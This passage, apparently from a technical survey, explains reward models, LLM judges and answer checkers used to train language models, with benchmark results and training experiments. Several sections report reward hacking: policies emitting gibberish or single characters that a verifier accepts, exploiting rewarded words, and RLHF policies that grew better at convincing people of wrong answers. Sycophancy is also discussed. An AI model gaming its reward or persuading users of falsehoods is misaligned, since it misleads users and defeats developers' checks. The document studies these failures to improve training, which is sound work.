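Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models with the policies trained on them using PPO. They tested the policies on math, code and safety benchmarks, so this comparison comes closer to testing whether accurate reward models produce accurate policies. The reward models' scores on Liu and colleagues' benchmark had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results, compared with 0.21 for scores on *RewardBench*. With so few reward models, even the higher correlation is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

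For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of answers that are hard to judge because of their content. They reasoned that if a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions repeatedly and kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers, which gave 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Five leading reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and four of them scored exactly 50% on coding. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge.

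This comparison is stricter for judges than for reward models. A judge reads the two responses together and may favour whichever comes first, so Tan and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as errors. Random guessing would therefore get a judge about 25%, compared with 50% for a reward model, which scores each response separately.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models four responses to choose from, usually with only one correct, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A reward model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 80% of the time would pick the correct response on only about 51% of prompts, if the three comparisons were independent. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have already trained on them.

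One of the benchmark's six domains covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Otherwise training might teach the policy to always say "red".

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the paper, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers, 77.6% on math and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter u.

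Malik and colleagues ran a larger test of what these scores predict. They had each of 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, most of which have known answers or tests. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well its chosen responses did.

The link was much weaker for PPO training. Malik and colleagues tried 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies if they came from the same base model as the policy and had learned from similar kinds of prompts. Results dropped sharply when either condition was not met, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model. A good test score is useful for choosing a reward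 model for best-of-n, but for PPO training the score only helps rule out weak ones.

### Scores in 2026

Reward models have improved greatly since the 2024 tests. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. Its 2024 predecessor scored 70.1% and 62.3% with the same number of parameters, so the improvement can't be due to size. The paper's own judge, Skill-RM, is built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B and can consult criteria and reference answers or run code before it decides. It scores 91.5% and 82.1% on the same benchmarks. The leaders are also close on RewardBench 2, where Skill-RM scores 85.0% and the Skywork model 84.1%.

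The gains on PPE are smaller. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 reward models and judges. The best was another Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 75.1% on correctness and 70.6% on human votes. The best reward model in the original PPE tests had scored 69% and 67%. The other specialised reward models in the comparison, many of them from 2024, scored between 55% and 64% on correctness, so a developer who uses an older open reward model may benefit little from recent progress.

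Some of the recent gains may come from training on data that the tests also use. RM-Bench takes its math and code prompts from public datasets. Tan and colleagues suspect that the best reward models reached 97% on the reasoning pairs of *RewardBench* because developers often train on the same data. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites studies that question whether accuracy on fixed datasets predicts how well a reward model works in training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that RM-Bench scores from judges that see both responses are not directly comparable with those from reward models that score each response alone.

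### Length, flattery and mistaken raters

These tests measure bias towards longer responses better than they measure any other error. PPE reports separate results for votes in which the shorter response won. Starling-RM-34B matched 63% of all votes but only 39% of those votes. The figures for Athene-RM-70B were 67% and 56%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did slightly better when the shorter response won (63%) than overall (59%), so training on preferences doesn't always produce a strong bias towards longer responses.

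Length helps predict votes because longer answers often contain more useful detail. But Singhal and colleagues argued in 2023 that much of the apparent gain from RLHF came from policies learning to write longer answers.

Sycophancy, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy, affects the scores in a similar way. If a user states a mistaken belief and asks for comments, a rater who shares the belief may prefer the answer that confirms it. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. PPE, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 don't vary what the user claims to believe, so a reward model could score well on all four and still be sycophantic.

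Raters also misjudge correctness. Tan and colleagues argue that people with limited time can't reliably check difficult code or proofs, and may choose whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. Wang and colleagues examined responses in the HelpSteer2 dataset that several people had rated from 0 to 4. The ratings for correctness differed by at least 2 points for 42% of the responses, almost the same as the 43% for helpfulness, which is more a matter of opinion. Some of the disagreement about correctness may be over how to grade partly right answers, but raters evidently found correctness hard to judge.

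If a wrong answer persuades slightly more than half of raters, training can make it the policy's most frequent answer. Asking more raters would correct careless slips, but not a mistake that most raters share. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF had made policies better at convincing people that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

### Better data and judges that reason

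One remedy is better training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public preference datasets, one more useful for safety and recognising on-topic answers, the other for factual accuracy. For every base model they tried, combining the datasets gave a higher average score than using either alone. But a reward model also needs enough knowledge to recognise correct answers. For math, the choice of base model mattered far more than the choice of data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at math, did better than those built on Llama models ten times larger.

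Developers can also reduce the bias towards length by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, as DeepSeek did for R1. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, trained on data designed to counter several such biases, had the highest accuracy on code (74%) of any model in the PPE correctness tests. But it agreed with human voters slightly less often than the baseline that favours longer responses did. Removing a bias that raters share should lower a reward model's agreement with them, so a lower score on a preference test doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse. The policy trained using this reward model still came fourth of nine in the Arena votes.

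A reward model can also estimate how uncertain its scores are. Wang and colleagues' model produces a spread of possible scores for each response. Its top-ranked response was correct on 50.8% of PPE's MATH questions, which rose to 57.0% when the researchers set aside the 30% of questions where its choice was least certain. The average gain across PPE's five correctness benchmarks was 2.8 percentage points, so most of the errors were among its more certain choices.

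The larger gains have come from judges that reason before they decide. The Arena-Hard prompt has a judge write its own answer before comparing the two responses with it. On PPE's correctness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% with this prompt and 59% with a different one. Nearly all of the improvement was in math and general knowledge, and its score on code rose only from 52% to 54%. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning effort and 80.9% at its highest, far above GPT-4o.

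Tan and colleagues found that most models were about as good at judging answers as at solving the same problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly. Coding was an exception, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. A model that can write a working program may therefore still miss an error in another program.

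A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore trains judges on their justifications as well as their verdicts, and reports consistent gains over training on verdicts alone.

A reasoning judge takes time and computing power because it writes out an analysis for every comparison. A reward model scores each response in a single pass, and the best ones now come close to o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeBench. Relying on judges also makes the finished policy harder to evaluate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the test is circular if a judge from the same family supplies the reward and then evaluates the policy. A policy that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would get high marks for them. For questions with known answers, a checker can provide a separate test.

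## Building a checker for correct answers

A developer builds a checker by deciding what counts as a right answer and writing a program that recognises one. The program can compare a final answer with a known one, run code against tests, inspect a response's format or check a formal proof. Where fixed rules can't cover all the ways of writing a right answer, a language model can compare the answers instead. Each method tests only part of what makes a response correct.

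### Matching a math answer

The checker first finds the answer. The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box or between tags, and the program searches the response for that marker. It then removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest comparison checks whether the two strings are identical. A numerical comparison accepts values within a small tolerance, and a symbolic one uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. If the reference is 1/2, a string comparison rejects 0.5, while the other two accept it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives harder cases, such as matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or $0.5\pi$ with 90° in a geometry problem.

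Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four math checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In the default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the mistakes. For example, the checker could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added.

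One of the four also accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. Xin found that it accepted all answers that were one too high when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected them all below that.

Developers can catch some of these faults before training. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the model's developers reviewed by hand how each available checker parsed and judged a sample of problems and solutions, and dropped two checkers as a result. The report warns that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

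A pass guarantees only that the extracted answer matches the stored one under the checker's rules. The reasoning may still be wrong, for instance if two errors cancel out, and the stored answer may be wrong too. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats wrong stored answers as a more persistent problem than faulty checkers, because engineers can often fix a checker but can't easily recheck a very large dataset. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 62% of one sample of questions that ask for a database query had annotation errors.

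Some answers can be checked without a stored solution. Filling in a Sudoku grid is hard, but a short program can check a finished grid against the rules. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that generate puzzles, each with its own checker, and kept 418 of them after filtering. One asks for the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers. Its checker computes the lowest total itself and compares it with the number in the policy's answer tags. A model can therefore write a checker for problems it could not solve by reasoning in words. However, if the code misrepresents the problem, a wrong answer can pass.

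### Running code and checking format

To check code, the checker extracts the program from the response and runs tests on it. Passing guarantees only that the program gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs. For example, a sorting function that returns its input unchanged passes a test on the list 1, 2, 3 because the list is already sorted.

MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on the original tests and collected 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests. An audit confirmed a real bug in about 48% of them. The original tests were too weak to catch these bugs, but failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program has a bug.

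Tests for larger programs have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real software. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that searched for patches that passed the tests but were known to be wrong, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Language models could not reliably improve the tests, since 62% of the repaired tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

Format checks are the simplest to write. Code can count words, look for a required phrase or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with g. A well-written check is rarely wrong because the property is in the text itself. But a poem that passes may still be nonsense, so developers often combine a format check with another reward. He and colleagues multiply the score for the answer by a format score, which is 1 if the response has the required tags and 0 otherwise, so a right answer outside the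 tags earns nothing.

### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A developer writes the theorem as a formal statement, the policy writes a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts the proof only if it establishes the statement. Checking the proof gives a much stronger guarantee than matching a final answer because it covers all the reasoning. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which may not mean what the developer intended.

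Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems. Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else in Lean. Other statements left out part of the question or contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Automatic checks on 13 versions of the five sets produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, a computer proof confirmed that the statement was unprovable or vacuously true.

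A faulty statement can make a problem harder or easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove, and neither solved any. Once the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. By contrast, an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős Problem 124 because the formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind.

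The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even when the kernel had not verified a theorem, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A proof can also cite an axiom that asserts the result. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that the checker list the axioms each proof uses and forbid unsafe shortcuts.

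Lean cannot confirm that a formal statement matches its source, so someone has to compare them. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes one way to look for mismatches. The researchers had a GPT-6-Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a result stronger than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the published results they had relied on. This search exposed a published statement that was wrong but faithfully formalized, and a formal statement that did not match its source. The researchers then proved the published results in Lean one by one and read the main formal statements themselves.

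### Asking a model to compare answers

A model-based verifier, like the one DeepSeek used while preparing data for R1, can match "3 hours" to "180 minutes" without a hand-written rule. A generative verifier usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative one gives the verdict directly. Either verdict is a model's estimate, so a pass does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

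Huang and colleagues compared such verifiers with rule-based checkers on 8,000 responses to problems from four math datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample. On responses from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were right, but the rules accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. The rules missed more right answers when stronger models wrote the responses, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

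The researchers then built a hybrid that uses a model to check only the responses that the rules reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on each reward. The policy averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks with the hybrid and 55.0% with rules alone, but training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared rule-based and model-based verifiers in training and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check.

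A more accurate verifier did not always improve training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the hybrid's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which raised its recall on responses the rules had rejected from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training iterations with the new verifier, the reward rose sharply, but GPT-4o's rating of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Even the best version of the policy, from before the collapse, averaged only 55.6%.

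They then tried 13 such tricks on a range of verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 62% of wrong answers that came with a certain kind of explanation. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the tricks on average, but a math-specialised model of the same size accepted 12%, so size alone doesn't protect a verifier. The discriminative verifier xVerify-3B rejected almost all of them, and when a policy was trained with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues attribute this to xVerify writing no reasoning that a response could steer. But xVerify also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

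The original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted many of the tricks too, although no policy had exploited it in training. A stronger policy might have found them, so one training run without exploitation is weak evidence that a verifier is robust.

### How much signal a checker gives

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared several scorers on 250 math problems that are hard to check or hard to solve, as part of designing HERO, a training method that uses a checker and a reward model together. Three language models each answered every problem once, giving 750 responses. One scorer, AceMath-7B-RM, is a reward model for mathematics, so the researchers counted a response as accepted if its score reached a threshold.

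In the table, recall is the share of correct responses that the scorer accepts, and precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate.

| Scorer | Recall ($t$) | Precision | Wrong responses accepted ($f$) | $t - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward, from the verl training library | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 0.098 |
| Rules: math_verify, as set up in verl | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.684 |
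| Rules: Math-Verify library used directly | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 0.370 |
| Generative verifier: general-verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 0.432 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 0.453 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% | 0.507 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 0.499 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 0.443 |

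Half of the problems were chosen because checkers tend to misjudge their answers, so the rules would do better on ordinary problems. The 30-point gap between the second and third rows fits Xin's finding that set-up matters as much as the choice of library.

A short calculation shows what these rates mean for training. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy's response is right. A right response earns a reward of 1 with probability $t$, and a wrong one with probability $f$, so the expected reward is

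$$t\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

The first term, $f$, is the expected reward of a policy that is always wrong. The slope, $t - f$, is how much the expected reward rises as accuracy goes from 0 to 1. With a perfect checker the slope is 1. It is 0.684 for the best rule-based checker and 0.453 for the reward model at the lowest threshold, even though the reward model accepts far more of the right answers. If accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, the expected reward rises by 0.171 with the rule-based checker and 0.113 with the reward model.

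Statisticians call this slope Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how it affects GRPO. Right responses earn $t$ on average and wrong ones $f$. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both and divides by the same standard deviation, so in a large group the average advantages of right and wrong responses differ by

$$\frac{t-f}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

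For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the difference is 2.31 with a perfect checker, 1.82 with the best rule-based checker and 0.92 with the reward model at threshold 1. If the slope is zero, right and wrong responses get the same average reward, and the policy learns nothing about correctness. If the slope is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this pattern by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward.

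GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when the checker rejects every response in the group, and low recall makes this more likely, especially in small groups. If the same policy writes eight responses, a perfect checker rejects all eight about 10% of the time. The checker with 10.1% recall would reject all eight about 80% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. In practice, a checker that can't parse a prompt's reference answer will probably reject every correct response to that prompt.

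### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

This calculation assumes that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether a response is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call checker errors that fit this assumption random. The policy cannot make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted by writing it differently, so it can raise its expected reward only by being right more often. Over many samples the errors partly cancel, and their main effect is to weaken the training signal.

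Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and sometimes reversing the rewards for the whole group of responses to a prompt. Reversing a fraction $e$ of the groups gives a slope of $1 - 2e$. With 20% reversed, the average result was within 1 percentage point of training without errors. With 30% it was about 2 points lower, and with 40% it fell substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the differences at 20% and 30%, and the result at 20% is compatible with a loss of nearly 3 points. Independent errors did more damage. When they reversed the rewards of 10% of individual responses, the best result fell by 3.6 points, although they ran that test only twice.

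Random errors can also lower the final accuracy, especially with a KL penalty. Training multiplies the odds of a right response by $e^{(t-f)/\beta}$, according to the formula for the best policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that starts at 25% accuracy would reach about 71% with a perfect checker but only 45% with a slope $t-f$ of 0.453, however long it trained. Some models also tolerate much less noise than the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the slope was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence for tolerance comes largely from one model family.

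An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the response. Suppose that a checker is perfect except that it accepts any response containing a certain word, and that the policy uses the word in a share $w$ of its responses, right or wrong. The expected reward is then

$$w + (1-w)\,p.$$

The policy can now raise its reward by using the word more often. As $w$ approaches 1, nearly every response earns a reward, and the slope approaches zero. The false-positive rate measured before training may have been tiny, because the policy rarely used the word then.

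Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment on sums of decimal numbers, with two small models that could reach about 90% accuracy when the checker was accurate. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models started with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Rewarding "Certainly" did limited harm because responses containing it tended to be right, whereas the code-like responses tended to be wrong.

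The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much its errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and the policies stopped improving. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the reward pushed the answers in one direction.

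Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because the policy can learn to avoid them and still has to be right to earn a reward. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at the sums, after a delay. But if a checker rejects every correct answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject.

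Some systematic false positives do not get worse with training. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the policy scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than one trained on the extra tests. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over the 400 training steps, or when Zhang continued training to 800. The untrained model already wrote such programs, and each was specific to its task, so there was probably no general trick to learn. The experiment covered only small models and short programs.

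Wrong reference answers can do more damage if they match mistakes the policy already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that replacing 10% of the references with a model's own wrong answers lowered the average score across five math benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. They recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training.

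## What training against a checker changes

Training on a preference reward model and training on a checker can use the same objective and algorithm, but they are difficult for different reasons. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey that developers training on preferences have to estimate a hidden reward from noisy choices by people who disagree. With a checker, developers define the reward themselves, and the hard part is finding responses that earn it, since the policy may almost never produce a right answer on a difficult problem.

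If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both right and wrong ones, as GRPO requires, with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If the policy samples 16 responses to a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is 81% for a problem it solves one time in ten, 15% for one it solves one time in a hundred, and 1.6% for one it solves one time in a thousand. When all 16 are wrong, their scores tie and the policy has no better response to learn from, so it learns mostly from problems it already solves sometimes. A preference reward model doesn't have this limit because its scores rarely tie.

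### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*. They trained Llama 3.1 models first on sample answers, then with DPO on preference pairs, and finally against checkers. For the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the last stage used 29,946 prompts. Half were training problems from GSM8K and MATH, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. A response received a reward of 10 if it passed and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 10 if it reached the length limit before finishing. They used PPO with a KL penalty. Preferences still played a small part in this stage, because PPO's value model worked best when it started as a copy of a preference reward model.

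The table shows scores before and after the checker stage. IFEval tests the kinds of constraints used in training. MMLU, PopQA and TruthfulQA test knowledge, and AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test judged by a language model.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after | 405B before | 405B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
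| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.1 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 | – | – |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Scores rose on the tasks that had checkers, mostly by small amounts. These gains may be slightly overstated, since Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B version for its results on MATH and IFEval. The largest gain was 7.4 points on MATH for the 405B model, but part of it reversed a loss from the previous stage, when DPO lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9.

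The fall in safety at 8B came mostly from one of the six tests, a set of 300 "Do Anything Now" prompts written to get a model to ignore its rules. The model's score on that test dropped from 69.7 to 62.0, while its scores on two others rose slightly. Preference training had lowered the safety average more, from 93.1 to 87.2. At 405B, the checker stage raised the average. These results don't show that checkers make models unsafe in general, but the checkers' verdicts did nothing to protect safety.

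Some 8B runs that optimized harder against the checkers reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other benchmarks. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Two months later, DeepSeek left out both the sample answers and the preferences. It trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's reward was the sum of two equally weighted, rule-based scores, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. DeepSeek used no trained reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen the models being trained exploit such reward models in long runs.

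Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, so the policy wrote about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several responses raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the policy began to re-examine its own steps. Its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Nobody had written examples of this behaviour for it to copy in this stage. Part of the gain depended on allowing longer responses. Both accuracy and length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

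The reward didn't depend on whether people could follow the reasoning, so nothing corrected R1-Zero's mixing of Chinese and English. The model was also weak at writing and open-domain questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on preferences and further training on sample answers.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that a checker can be enough to produce long, accurate reasoning. DeepSeek did not train a matching model against a preference reward model, so the result is not evidence that a preference reward would have failed at the same task. Testing that would require an experiment in which only the reward differs.

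### The same policy under both rewards

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the reward between runs. In one run, a rule-based checker scored answers to competition math problems. In another, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the preference reward model that did well on correctness tests, scored answers to the same problems without access to reference answers. A third run used that reward model on chat prompts from UltraFeedback.

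| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Math prompts, checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Math prompts, preference reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, preference reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

Training against the checker gave the best math and code scores, but only narrowly. Even the policy trained only on chat prompts came within a point on MATH500, and trailed clearly only on the hardest problems and one of the code tests. Training against the checker also improved chat a good deal, since the base model could barely hold a conversation, but the resulting score was less than half that of the policy trained on chat prompts. That gap remained on a chat benchmark that corrects for length and formatting.

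An error analysis suggests that all three policies learned more than how to format their answers. On MATH500, the base model reasoned correctly but got the format wrong on only 1.8% of problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% in the base model to about 20% in all three runs.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* includes a similar comparison, with a less favourable result for preferences. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, which had already had extensive post-training, on 3,000 math problems with easily checked answers. Its average score on five math competitions was 35.2% before this training, 37.3% after training with the same Skywork reward model, and 39.6% after training with the Math-Verify checker. The checker-trained model scored 1 to 6 points higher than the Skywork-trained one on four of the competitions and nearly 7 points lower on the fifth, so the averages are somewhat noisy.

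The ranking disappeared when training used 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify can't reliably compare. The policy reached 36.0% with the reward model and 35.7% with the checker, hardly better than with no training. When trained on the same problems with a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it scores, it reached 43.4%. The judge had learned from labels of right and wrong, and it saw no reference answers for these problems. Poor scoring of answers, rather than the difficulty of the problems, had limited the policy's improvement.

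The two experiments had different starting points. A raw base model has many easy improvements to make, and a good preference reward model seems to track correctness well enough to guide them. A policy that has already made those improvements needs finer judgements, which would explain why the checker's lead was wider in that experiment. However, the evidence for this explanation is limited to two small models, and both runs were much shorter than R1-Zero's.

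### New ability or better odds

If so many kinds of reward produce similar gains, the gains may come more from the base model than from the reward. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of passing is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time, while a trained model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. At $k = 1$, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 2%. At $k = 256$, the base model averages about 99%, while the trained model reaches only 50%.

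In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families, on math, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at $k = 128$. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

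A model can also guess the right number given enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved, it gave at least one sound solution to 24. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. The evidence from AIME 2024 is weaker and covers fewer problems, with sound solutions to five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. Guessing explains little of the result, at least on these problems.

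In theory, the objective should not reduce coverage. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward of 1 for right answers can only increase their share on each training problem, so pass@k should never fall on any of them. Practical training differs because each update uses only a handful of samples, and because all problems share the same weights, so a habit that helps on one problem can displace the approach that another needs.

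Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the loss of diversity to rewarding correct samples. Suppose the next token could be "7" with probability 0.5, "2" with 0.3 or "6" with 0.2, and only "7" and "2" can lead to a right answer. If the policy samples "7" and succeeds, the update raises the raw score of "7" in proportion to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. It lowers "2" by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and "6" by only $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$, so the good alternative loses more than the bad one. If the policy instead samples "6" and fails, the update lowers "6" by 0.16 and raises both good options, "7" by 0.10 and "2" by 0.06.

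When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained only by rewarding right answers, its pass@1 improved, but its pass@$k$ fell below the base model's once $k$ passed 8. Training it only by punishing wrong answers gave a pass@1 similar to that of ordinary PPO and GRPO. Its pass@256 also matched or exceeded the base model's, while PPO and GRPO generally fell below it. Training against a checker therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage.

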